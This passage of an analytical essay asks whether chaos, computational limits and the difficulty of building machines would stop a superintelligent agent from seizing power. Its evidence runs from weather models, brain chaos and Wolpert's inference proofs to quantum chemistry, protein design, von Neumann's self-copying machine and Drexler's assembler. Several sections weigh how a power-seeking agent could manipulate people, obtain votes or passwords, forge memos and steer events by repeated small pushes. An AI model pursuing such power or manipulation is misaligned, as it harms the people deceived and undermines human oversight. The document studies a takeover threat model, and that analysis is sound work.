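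It is also unclear how much these models reveal about the atmosphere's own limits. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a test of four recent AI weather models, which correctly reproduced the spread of errors to larger scales but poorly captured the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions, though they think this omission helps the forecasts. In their toy atmosphere of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, models given only the slow variables, at widely spaced moments, predicted them about seven times more accurately than models given everything. An agent that tracked every gust from slightly wrong data might therefore forecast worse than one that had learned only the gusts' usual effect on larger patterns.

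Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly. If so, the limit on weather forecasting is at least 30 days. That would leave much more room for improvement, but an agent planning a year ahead still couldn't know the date of a storm.

### Predicting people

An agent seeking power would probably care more about predicting people than about predicting storms. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence on whether people are chaotic. The evidence is firmest for small parts of the nervous system. Single nerve cells can behave chaotically in mathematical models and in experiments. Small networks of nerve cells can too, and in one network from guinea pigs the uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. The retina responds regularly to a light that flashes fewer than nine times a second. At faster rates its response repeats only every second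 flash, then every fourth, and above 15 flashes a second it becomes chaotic.

The clearest evidence of chaos in the whole brain comes from epileptic seizures, during which uncertainty doubles in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of ordinary brain activity show chaos or merely noise.

Heninger and Johnson say they will show that neurons and small networks can be chaotic. They think it only "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, and "plausible" that people depend on amplified atomic uncertainty for some of the things they can do. For atomic uncertainty to reach behaviour, every level from molecules to the whole brain would have to amplify it rather than average it away, and nobody has shown that every level does.

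People can behave predictably even if their brains are chaotic. A commuter's choice of train may be predictable for months even if her neurons are unpredictable a second ahead. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is easy to foresee, but concludes that no one could completely predict or control a brain. That may well be true if it means predicting or controlling the firing of every neuron, but an agent wouldn't need to do that to get someone's vote or password.

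*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) concludes that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear. A superintelligence could not simulate a particular person, test thousands of messages and pick one that was certain to work. It would have to rely on rules of thumb about how people tend to react, though con artists already manipulate people without such simulations. AI Impacts suggests checking how successful the most capable human brainwashers have been, but says it has not done so. It also doubts that chaos would let people with narrower AI tools compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

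### Steering instead of forecasting

A power-seeking agent can often bring about the outcomes it needs without a long forecast. For example, Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so it spends little time among the chaotic bumpers. In an online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, limited mainly by fatigue. The same discussion includes the objection that the 12-bounce limit has no bearing on skill, since Heninger's conclusion would be the same if the number were 120.

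Repeated correction overcomes chaos by removing errors before they grow large. Suppose someone could measure the ball after every bounce and put it back on course to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and a new correction would remove most of it. Nobody would need the 12-bounce forecast. According to the long comment, fast corrections, strong pushes and good predictions can substitute for one another. Fusion reactors confine turbulent plasma with control systems that are fast but not especially sophisticated. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down without any prediction if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

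The agent can also choose plans that work whatever the unpredictable part does. Someone who wants to limit hurricane damage could change the tax and insurance rules that encourage people to build holiday homes on exposed coasts, which doesn't require forecasting storms months ahead. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also imply that people can do little, yet they have learned to do a great deal in the same chaotic world. Chaos would severely limit the agent only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, and it is difficult to see how anyone could show that.

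An agent can aim a small push in a chaotic system only about as far ahead as it can forecast. Beyond that, the push still changes what happens, but the agent can't predict how. This limits the hope of some defenders of superintelligence, who treat chaos as an opportunity because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. On Heninger's table, shifting the ball by the width of an atom moves it 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, but to know which way it will move, the agent has to know its starting position even more precisely than that.

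Control has physical requirements too. AI Impacts points out that a controller must be able to apply the same kind of influence as the disturbances it is meant to cancel, and must act before they grow too large. Controlling the weather would mean adjusting the inputs every day. If atomic noise shapes what people do, complete control of a person would take atomic-scale adjustments inside the brain, many times a minute at least. If some level of the brain averages the noise away, influence from outside might be enough.

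### Opponents who correct and randomise

Unlike a pinball, people who notice a disruption to their plans will usually correct it. If a forged memo sends a shipment to the wrong port, someone makes a phone call and the shipment is turned around. Such corrections shrink a disturbance just as the agent's own corrections do, so the effect of a single small push tends to fade. The agent then has to keep pushing or push harder, and either makes the agent easier to notice.

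People can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with equal probability will on average win a third of the games, draw a third and lose a third, even against a superintelligence. Guards who roll dice to vary their rounds and people who use randomly generated passwords rely on the same defence.

Randomising works only until the choice becomes visible. The long comment mentions a robot from the Ishikawa laboratory that wins at rock-paper-scissors by watching its opponent's hand with a high-speed camera and reacting to the shape as it forms. Randomising also requires several options that are about equally good. A general can toss a coin between two decent routes, but if one of the two is a swamp, the enemy can predict that he will take the other.

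### Predictors inside the world

Two agents trying to predict each other face a limit that does not come from chaos. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves that no device inside a universe can correctly infer everything about it. He considers all the histories that the laws allow. A device has a setup, which includes the question it is asked, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

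The proof constructs a question that the device must answer wrongly. Each state of the world in which the device is displaying "yes" at eleven o'clock will have become some other state by noon, and these noon states form a set. Before eleven, someone asks the device whether the world at noon will lie outside this set. If it displays "yes" at eleven, the world will be inside the set, and if it displays "no", the world will be outside, so both answers are wrong. More computing time wouldn't help, nor would a program that already contained the right answer. Adding a second device to catch the first one's mistakes doesn't help either, because the pair counts as a single larger device with an unanswerable question of its own.

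The second result is that two devices that can be set up independently of each other can't each infer the other. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, illustrates this with Bob and Alice. Bob has to say whether Alice is thinking "yes", while Alice has to say whether Bob is not thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

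Both proofs hold in a finite, deterministic universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for devices that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. They rule out an infallible, all-purpose predictor inside the world it predicts. They don't apply to Laplace's intelligence if it observes the universe from outside, but an agent that wants power has to be inside the universe.

The proofs still allow a great deal of foresight. For any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, and Wolpert notes that the limits are often irrelevant in practice because people usually want answers to particular questions. The two results also concern guaranteed answers, so they don't exclude a device that is nearly always right. They don't protect an agent's rivals either, because among any number of devices that can be set up independently, one might infer all the others, as long as none of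 them could infer it.

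## Computing a working design from the laws

To design a machine that nobody has built, an agent has to calculate how the machine will behave. It can choose a machine whose behavior doesn't depend on next year's weather or a rival's plans, but the calculation may still be too hard, even if the agent knows the laws completely.

Chemists have been in roughly this position for a century. In 1929, three years after Erwin Schrödinger published the central equation of quantum mechanics, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that physicists now knew all the laws behind chemistry, but that applying them exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". Laughlin and Pines point out in *The Theory of Everything* (2000) that Schrödinger's equation contains little more than the charges and masses of electrons and nuclei and one constant of nature, yet it covers air, water, rocks, fire and people.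 Chemists lacked the computing power to solve it for most molecules, and they took decades to learn which parts of the problem they could safely simplify.

### The cost of an exact answer

A row of 300 coins takes 300 digits to describe, one for each head or tail. Three hundred quantum particles with two states each can be in a combination of all the possible arrangements at once, so an exact description needs a separate number for each of the 2³⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers. If every atom in the visible universe stored ten billion of these numbers, only about half would fit. Each extra particle doubles the total, so a computer with a million times the memory could handle only about 20 more particles.

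Electrons in a molecule are harder to describe, because each one also has a position in three dimensions. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Kohn (1999) made a rough estimate using three adjustable numbers per coordinate. A molecule with 100 electrons has 300 coordinates and so needs 3³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10¹⁴³. Kohn rounded this up to 10¹⁵⁰ and warned that only the rough size of the exponent was meaningful. He called the obstacle an "exponential wall". Laughlin and Pines put the limit for accurate solutions at about ten particles and thought that no computer would ever exceed it. Even an agent with unlimited tools would run out of matter if it tried to store the whole description in ordinary memory.

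A designer rarely needs the full wave function. Kohn imagined a chemist whose approximate wave function for one small molecule has an overlap of 0.99 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. For 100 separate copies of the molecule, the overlap falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and for 1,000 copies it falls to about 0.00004. By this measure the approximation is worthless, but the energy it gives for each molecule is exactly as accurate as before, and the energy is usually what the chemist wanted.

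### Cheaper methods and their errors

Kohn's own contribution, density functional theory, uses this. It replaces the wave function with the electron density, which measures how concentrated the electrons are at each point in space and depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. The density is in principle enough to determine the lowest energy exactly, but nobody knows the exact formula that connects them, so chemists use approximations.

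The work in a typical density functional calculation grows as *n*³, where *n* is the size of the system, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 8. Coupled cluster theory, a more accurate alternative, starts from one simple arrangement of the electrons and adds corrections for how they avoid each other in pairs, in threes and so on. The work in its most popular version grows as *n*⁷, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 128. If each method took an hour for ten atoms, a hundred atoms would take about six weeks with density functional theory and more than 1,100 years with coupled cluster theory. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could handle a system 100 times larger with the first method but only about 7 times larger with the second.

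Density functional calculations take less computing than coupled cluster calculations, but they are less accurate. Chemists aim for errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole, which they call chemical accuracy, because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 5, and an error of 5 kilocalories per mole changes it by a factor of about 4,600. Coupled cluster calculations usually reach chemical accuracy for ordinary molecules, but they can fail badly when several arrangements of the electrons have similar energies. Density functional calculations are often wrong by several kilocalories per mole. The common versions also miss much of the weak attraction between molecules that aren't bonded to each other, unless the chemist adds a correction.

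An agent can tolerate errors of this size when predicting whether a rod will bend, but may not be able to when predicting which of two competing reactions will dominate.

### Worst cases and ordinary materials

Better methods may turn up, but computer scientists have proved that none can answer every question about known physics. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, studied the energy gap, which is the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest state and strongly affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. They devised a family of infinite flat materials, one for each possible input to a computer. The lowest state of each material encodes every step of the computer's run, and the forces between neighbouring particles add energy if the computer halts. The material has a gap if the computer eventually halts and no gap if it runs for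 ever. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will halt, so none can tell in every case whether a material has a gap.

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Cubitt and Lucia, 2018) extends the result to chains of particles. Some of these chains have a spectral gap until they reach a length too large for any procedure to compute, and then lose it. A researcher who simulated longer and longer chains would keep finding a gap and wrongly conclude that it persists at every length.

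A second group of results concerns finite systems. QMA is the class of problems whose answers a quantum computer could check quickly if given the right evidence. According to *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021), finding the lowest energy of a molecule's electrons is as hard as any problem in this class, even when the electrons may occupy only a fixed list of orbitals. Most specialists doubt that even a quantum computer could solve all such problems quickly. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007) proves that a fast way of computing the exact formula that density functional theory lacks would solve every problem in QMA.

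These theorems are about the worst cases, and a designer can avoid those. Despite Turing's proof, programmers routinely write loops that obviously end. Cubitt and colleagues accept that physicists can determine whether particular materials have a gap, and the materials in their proof are infinite, with forces chosen to run programs. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) says that a worst-case theorem for electrons "does not give any indication of the distance from the wall", so it leaves open how soon the difficulty starts. If a material's lowest-energy state is extremely hard to find, the material itself will probably fail to settle into it, just as window glass has never become a crystal, so a sensible designer wouldn't rely on that state.

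Ordinary matter also seems easier to compute than the theorems might suggest. Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, explains this by locality. Chemists can reason about one end of a molecule while mostly ignoring the other, because distant parts barely affect each other's identity. He attributes this partly to the laws of nature and partly to chemists' limited control over matter, which keeps them from making matter that breaks this pattern. An agent with far better tools could make such matter, and a large quantum computer would be an example, but the agent would have little reason to make a gear or a pump that way. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) also argues that the difficulty of computing an exact solution doesn't show that ordinary computers can't get close enough by other means. It acknowledges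 that some relevant chemical problems are too large for today's methods at the precision chemists want.

### An iron cluster in an enzyme

A calculation that some chemists thought was beyond ordinary computers has recently turned out to be within reach. It finds the lowest energy of a cluster of atoms in nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The reaction takes place at this cluster, which contains seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom. The cluster's many unpaired electrons made the calculation seem so difficult that it became a standard benchmark for quantum computers.

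In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) used ordinary computers to estimate that energy for a widely used model of the cluster. Their uncertainty was about 1 kilocalorie per mole, compared with an estimated error of 63 in an earlier calculation. The model allows 35 patterns of electron spin, and at least 78,750 arrangements once the possible positions of extra electrons are included. The researchers realised that most of the difficulty lay in the number of arrangements, since each one was fairly simple. They ran hundreds of quick calculations to rank the arrangements and used slower methods only for the best few.

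A more intelligent agent might have found this shortcut years earlier, because some of the delay came from a lack of ideas rather than a lack of computers. The century since Dirac is therefore a poor guide to how long such an agent would need. But the result is still far from a useful design. Zhai and colleagues note that the total energy they computed can't be measured, and that their model leaves out the surrounding protein and the motion of the atoms. Chan thinks that knowing the lowest energy does little to explain how the enzyme works. To explain that, chemists have to compare many versions of a system of a few hundred atoms, and density functional theory is the only practical method at that size.

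Quantum computers may help less than the exponential wall suggests. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of ordinary calculations with estimates for future error-corrected quantum computers. Even if the whole quantum machine cost an optimistic $7,000 an hour, ordinary computers would be cheaper for six of the seven chemical systems they studied. The exception was the nitrogenase cluster, where the result depended on which ordinary method they used and how they extrapolated from it.

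### More is different

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. Large collections of particles behave in new ways that take new concepts to understand. In his view, chemistry isn't just applied physics, and biology isn't just applied chemistry.

Anderson's simplest example is ammonia. Chemists draw the molecule as a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogens at the base. But the nitrogen slips through the base to the other side about 30 billion times a second, and the states that quantum theory treats as stationary are equal mixtures of the pyramid and its mirror image, so none of them has the shape that chemists draw. He challenged his readers to predict this flipping from the laws without first thinking of the pyramid. Heavier molecules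 flip more slowly, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips, so its shape is fixed and cannot be inferred from the symmetry of the laws.

Anderson's historical example is superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some cold materials. Physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had all the laws they needed, even though an experiment had already revealed it in 1911. Laughlin and Pines go further, saying that no one could work out such behaviour from the equations alone. They considered it "patently absurd" to predict what a protein does this way.

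An agent in the locked room could reply that it doesn't need the concepts in advance, because a simulation with enough atoms can form a crystal even if the programmer has never heard of crystals. That is sound in principle, since Anderson agreed that the laws govern everything. But the simulation must be large, long and accurate enough for the new behaviour to appear. The strongest claims about what calculation can't do have also weakened with time. Laughlin and Pines's favourite example was a family of copper-based superconductors that work at unusually high temperatures, which they thought nobody could explain from the equations, probably even in principle. In 2024, Chan reported that calculations on simplified models gave a fairly comprehensive picture of the possible lowest-energy states, though some were too close in energy to rank. How to design a material that superconducts at still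 higher temperatures remains an open question.

Anderson's point can even help a designer. If the behaviour of a large object hardly depends on its microscopic details, the designer can ignore most of them. Laughlin and Pines observe that sound travels through a crystal because the crystal is stiff, whatever its atoms are doing. People built sturdy bridges long before anyone knew atoms existed.

### Designs chosen to be predictable

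Exploratory engineering uses this freedom to work out what known physics allows people to build before anyone has the means to build it. The engineer Eric Drexler used it to argue for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build products by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. A scientist has to explain whatever nature supplies, but a designer can reject a thousand structures that are too hard to analyse and keep one that is simple, stiff and much stronger than it needs to be. The designer doesn't have to predict exactly how that structure will behave, because a safe bound on what could go wrong is enough.

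For example, heat makes every small part jiggle. If a part is held in place with stiffness *s*, its typical displacement is √(*kT*/*s*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the displacement is about 0.02 nanometres, or a fifth of the width of an atom. If the designer has overestimated the stiffness by a factor of two, the true displacement is about 0.03 nanometres. A machine that tolerates displacements of 0.2 nanometres will work either way, so the designer doesn't need to calculate the stiffness to within 1 per cent.

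The bound covers only the failure the designer thought of. When someone cuts a silicon crystal, the atoms at the new surface shift and bond with their neighbours, so a part designed with a clean-cut surface would have the wrong shape however stiff it was. An agent that knew the laws could discover this, but it would have to either think to check for it or simulate the whole part accurately enough for the shift to appear in the results.

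In *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, Yudkowsky partly defends Drexler's reasoning. He argues that anyone who says a simulated molecular gear wouldn't work must either find a flaw in the simulation or invent new physics. He compares the sceptics to people who inferred from a long record of crashes that the Wright brothers would crash too, although a good theory of aerodynamics would have predicted both the crashes and the successful flight. But he does not call the possibility of a nanofactory scientific knowledge, because nobody has calculated the behaviour of an entire nanofactory atom by atom, and abstract reasoning from good theories sometimes goes wrong.

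The Wright brothers had to test wing shapes by experiment, even though physicists had known the equations of air flow since the 1840s, because nobody could solve those equations for a wing. When the brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than published tables had led them to expect, they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes.

Even a correct design may be far from a working machine. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe exploratory engineering as working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and which of those future people could plausibly develop. They admit that the first part is much easier than the second. For the second, they assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and to automate any task that they can perform. On that basis they expect self-copying machines within the next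 few millennia, but an argument on that timescale doesn't show that an agent could gain power within a few years. They also cite a published design for a self-copying assembler that would weigh about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Because nobody knows how to build it, they treat that weight only as a lower limit and assume 30 grams instead.

### The case of proteins

Proteins are a good test of the argument because they are molecular machines whose shapes people have tried to predict and design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but for about fifty years they struggled to predict the shape from that order.

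The direct method is to simulate the chain as it folds. The atoms move so quickly that the simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and many proteins take around a millisecond to fold, so the simulation needs about a trillion steps. Even if a quantum calculation of the forces took only a thousandth of a second per step, far faster than anyone can manage for a whole protein, the simulation would take more than 30 years. David Shaw's research group did simulate the folding of twelve small proteins in 2011, using simpler formulas for the forces and a computer built for the purpose. But those formulas contain numbers that chemists had adjusted to fit both experiments and calculations.

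AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020 without simulating any folding. It is a neural network that learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century and deposited in a public archive. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so a pair that often changes together is probably in contact. This information comes from the history of life, and nobody could have derived it from Schrödinger's equation.

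In simplified mathematical models, no known method finds the lowest-energy fold quickly in every case, yet AlphaFold predicts protein folds well. Natural proteins are not the worst cases, because evolution has mostly removed the ones that fold unreliably. Laughlin and Pines were too pessimistic if they meant that nobody would predict such folds, but they were right that the answer would not come straight from the equations. AlphaFold needed a large collection of measurements, and no such collection exists for a new kind of machine.

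Protein design better supports the case for exploratory engineering. In 2003, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues made Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold nobody had seen in nature. Its measured structure matched the design to within about the width of an atom. At the time, 17 years before AlphaFold 2, nobody could reliably predict the shape of a natural protein. The designers had an easier task, because they could choose a regular shape and look for a sequence that strongly favoured it. They too had outside help, since their software scored designs partly by statistics from known structures.

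Protein design has since become much more reliable. BindCraft, a program that Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, designs proteins that stick to a chosen target, and between 10 and 100 per cent of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target. Antibodies are harder to design. The company Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that about 16 per cent of its system's antibody designs stuck to their targets, and that testing at most 20 designs per target produced at least one that worked for half of 52 targets. A few years earlier, researchers might have had to screen thousands of candidates. An agent with this skill would need far fewer tests, but it would still need a laboratory to find out which designs worked. Sticking to a target is also one of the simpler things a protein can do. An enzyme has to hold its atoms in the right places through every stage of a reaction, and small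 errors in energy matter much more there.

### Learning from calculations instead of measurements

An agent might calculate its own data instead of depending on laboratory data. For small molecules, good approximate solutions to Schrödinger's equation can replace experiments, and a neural network can learn from the results. This would make complete knowledge of the laws more useful, because the agent could generate as many reliable examples as its computing power allowed.

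Chan's account of drug design shows why such networks are needed. To calculate how strongly a drug sticks to a protein, a chemist has to simulate about 100 nanoseconds of the atoms' motion, which takes some 100 million evaluations of the forces. Finishing within a day leaves less than a millisecond for each evaluation. Density functional theory is usually accurate enough for this but much too slow. Chemists therefore train faster models on quantum calculations of smaller pieces of the system and hope that the models will be accurate for the whole.

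The training sets have become very large. Open Molecules 2025, which Meta and its partners released in May 2025, contains more than 100 million density functional calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about six billion processor-hours, or nearly 700,000 years on a single processor core. A network trained on them can estimate the forces in a new molecule in a tiny fraction of the time a density functional calculation would take. But it also learns the errors of density functional theory, because it is trained only on those calculations.

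Researchers can reduce those errors by training on better calculations. In 2025, a group at Microsoft used highly accurate energies for small molecules to train Skala, a new version of the central formula in density functional theory. The energies were calculated, so no laboratory had to make the molecules. Skala predicted the energy needed to break small molecules into separate atoms to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, using about as much computing time as ordinary density functional methods. If this approach extended to every kind of material, an agent that knew the laws could replace many experiments with computation.

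The accurate calculations are feasible only for small systems, though, and a neural network is most reliable for systems that resemble its training examples. A designer can therefore build large machines out of small, familiar pieces whose interactions are easy to check. Predictions are more likely to be wrong when a design depends on behavior that small pieces don't show, such as a surface rearranging itself or the electrons in a group of metal atoms acting together. In those cases, two approximate methods may agree because they share the same error. If no accurate calculation is feasible, the agent has to make the part and measure it.

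## What unlimited tools could and could not build

An agent that has to make a part before measuring it needs a machine to make the part. On the most generous reading of "unlimited tools", the agent starts with a universal constructor. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how such a machine could build copies of itself.

### Building from a description

Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* discusses a puzzle. Living things have offspring as complicated as they are, and over many generations some of their descendants become more complicated. But a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that machines can only produce objects simpler than themselves. Von Neumann's answer was a machine with three units and a description.

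The description is a chain of rigid pieces that encodes in binary the steps for building an object. The builder reads it and assembles the object from loose parts floating nearby, using up the description as it goes. The copier turns one description into two. The controller runs the copier and then the builder, attaches the spare description to the finished object, and cuts both loose.

Given a description of a bicycle, the machine would produce a bicycle with its plans attached. To make the machine reproduce itself, von Neumann gave it its own description. If A, B and C are the three units and φ(X) is the description of X, then A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) produces another A + B + C with another φ(A + B + C), which can do the same. This uses up the parent's description, so the copier has to make three copies for the parent to keep reproducing too.

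The builder follows the description as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, explains that using the description in both ways avoids an infinite regress. A description of everything in the offspring would have to describe the offspring's own description, including the part about the description, and so on. The copier avoids this by duplicating the existing description. Without that copy, the offspring would be otherwise complete but could not reproduce. A machine could instead try to copy itself by inspecting its own parts, but these connect in every direction, and von Neumann thought that keeping track of them would be much harder than copying a chain link by link.

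Cells divide the work in a similar way. Ribosomes follow genetic instructions to make proteins, while other molecules copy the DNA that holds those instructions. Von Neumann described this logic before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In *Tests of constructor theory* (2026), Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral argue that nothing complex could reproduce accurately without it, unless the laws of physics already contained the design.

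Von Neumann wrote that by assuming a stock of ready-made parts, he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. His machine floats among an unlimited supply of girders, muscles and switches, and he postponed the question of where its energy comes from. He later moved the design into a cellular automaton, where it doesn't need to find materials or fuel. Even there, it is "universal" only in a limited sense. The working version that Pesavento describes in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* can build any pattern of cells that stays inactive until something starts it.

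### Whatever the laws do not forbid

The physicist David Deutsch has defended the much stronger claim that people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid, if they have the right knowledge. The claim is part of constructor theory, his proposal to restate physics as an account of which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again. Catalysts and factories are approximate examples. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) calls a transformation possible if the laws set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or how well the constructor could keep its ability to do so.

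Deutsch argues for the claim by contradiction. If no law forbade some transformation, but nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew, then the transformation would be impossible everywhere and always. A truth of that kind is a law of nature, so a law would forbid the transformation after all. An obstacle must therefore either follow from a law or give way to enough knowledge. Deutsch said more bluntly that "there is no third possibility" in a published conversation, also from 2012 and also called *Constructor Theory*.

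The argument works partly because Deutsch counts any permanent barrier as a law, including one that nobody has discovered. An engineer therefore can't establish that a machine is possible merely by failing to find a law against it. An agent that knew every law would be better placed, but it might still be unable to tell whether a particular machine was possible. Cubitt and colleagues proved, in a theorem about energy gaps, that some consequences of known laws can't be calculated by any general method.

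Deutsch also excludes most of the obstacles that would delay an ambitious agent. He sets aside a lack of knowledge or wealth as "parochial", and by wealth he means the transformations someone can already perform without learning anything new. A laboratory without the right equipment is poor in this sense. His definition of a possible transformation sets no deadline, so one that takes a billion years still qualifies. The simplest machine for a simple job can also be enormous. Deutsch suggests that making a single Higgs particle from hydrogen may require an accelerator kilometres across.

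Adding a resource limit or a deadline to a task makes it a different task, which may be impossible even if the original is possible. For example, relativity allows someone to turn one gram of hydrogen into two grams of gold only if they supply at least the energy equivalent of the extra gram, about 25 gigawatt-hours. Making the gold may be possible, but making it with only 20 gigawatt-hours is not. Similarly, it may be possible to build a self-copying factory but not to build one within a year, starting from a given laboratory. An agent that wants power quickly needs to know which tasks are possible within such limits, and Deutsch's principle does not help decide that.

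The principle does require that a chain of construction can start from naturally occurring materials, though the chain can be any length. If a machine could keep working once it existed, but nobody could ever build it from those materials, Deutsch would call its task impossible.

Deutsch thinks a universal constructor, a machine able to perform every possible task, can probably exist. A programmable robot with good hands could build whatever human engineers can learn to build. If engineers of another species could build things humans can't, their robot could work alongside the human one, and he finds it implausible that any law would prevent the two from cooperating. This argument is a reason to expect such a machine, but it isn't a proof. *Origins of Life* (2017) called the machine's existence an open problem, and in June 2026 Marletto and colleagues still expected a proof but did not have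 one.

Marletto and colleagues also say that a universal constructor must be large. Its user supplies only knowledge, so it has to find its own power and raw materials and repair itself. In 2012 Deutsch left open whether the smallest one might be the size of a molecule, and so could become the centrepiece of nanotechnology. If Marletto and colleagues are right, a molecule-sized machine can at best be one component of a universal constructor, and the agent needs something closer to an industrial economy.

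### Arrangements out of reach

Even with no deadline, an agent with finite space and energy could not produce every conceivable arrangement of matter. Suppose a machine chooses each step from 1,000 possible operations. In *n* steps it can make at most 1,000ⁿ different things. But 300 quantum particles with two states each have so many distinguishable joint states that reaching most of them, even roughly, would take around 10⁹⁰ steps. A machine running at a trillion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁹ steps. In 2011, David Poulin and colleagues proved more generally that nearly all the states quantum theory allows would take exponentially long to produce.

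Self-copying has a quantum limit too. Pati and Braunstein (2003), in *Quantum mechanical Universal constructor*, asked whether von Neumann's machine could reproduce any quantum state, given a program for it. Two quantum states can overlap, which means no measurement reliably tells them apart. Physical law keeps the total overlap between two isolated systems constant, but making a second copy of each state squares their overlap, turning 0.9 into 0.81. The machine therefore can't copy both states unless their programs are perfectly distinguishable. Since even one particle has a continuous range of states, a machine that handled all of them would need infinitely many distinguishable programs, and therefore infinite memory.

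Neither result would hinder an agent that wanted to build motors and computers. The unreachable states are mostly complicated quantum combinations with no obvious use, whereas a designer can specify a gear by listing the positions of its atoms. Pati and Braunstein's proof doesn't rule out machines that copy ordinary, perfectly distinguishable information, as cells do, or machines that copy quantum states imperfectly. Deutsch's principle also survives, because it requires only accuracy short of perfection, though some of the tasks it classifies as possible would take longer than the age of the universe.

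Another worry is that the state in which the universe began might rule out some arrangements that no law forbids. *A Note on Constructor-Theoretic 'Possibility'* (2025), a blog post, raises this worry with the example of a planet-sized bust of Napoleon. According to the post, Deutsch replies that something very close to the bust would still be possible, and that if the starting state ruled out every such bust, this would be a regularity that itself needed explaining. The post asks whether it would be just as striking a regularity if the starting state allowed an approximation to everything. This is a good question for the foundations of physics, but it gives no reason to think that the starting state blocks any particular machine.

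### Drexler's assembler and Smalley's fingers

The best-known proposal for a real machine of this kind is Drexler's assembler. He described it for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). An assembler would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a growing structure so that a bond formed only there, then repeat the operation under the control of a program. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, mixed molecules collide at random until they react. Assemblers that could build more assemblers would reproduce as von Neumann's machine would, but from simple molecules instead of ready-made girders.

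Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could never work. His "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler would need more fingers than could fit into the space available, which is about a nanometre wide. When an atom forms a bond, perhaps a dozen neighbouring atoms shift as well, and Smalley thought the machine would need to hold every one of them with fingers that were also made of atoms. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom might stay bonded to the finger carrying it instead of moving to the product.

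Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter published by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. He wrote that his assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules and let them react through ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. A ribosome brings an amino acid to the end of the growing protein at a suitable angle, and the atoms rearrange themselves without the ribosome holding each one in place.

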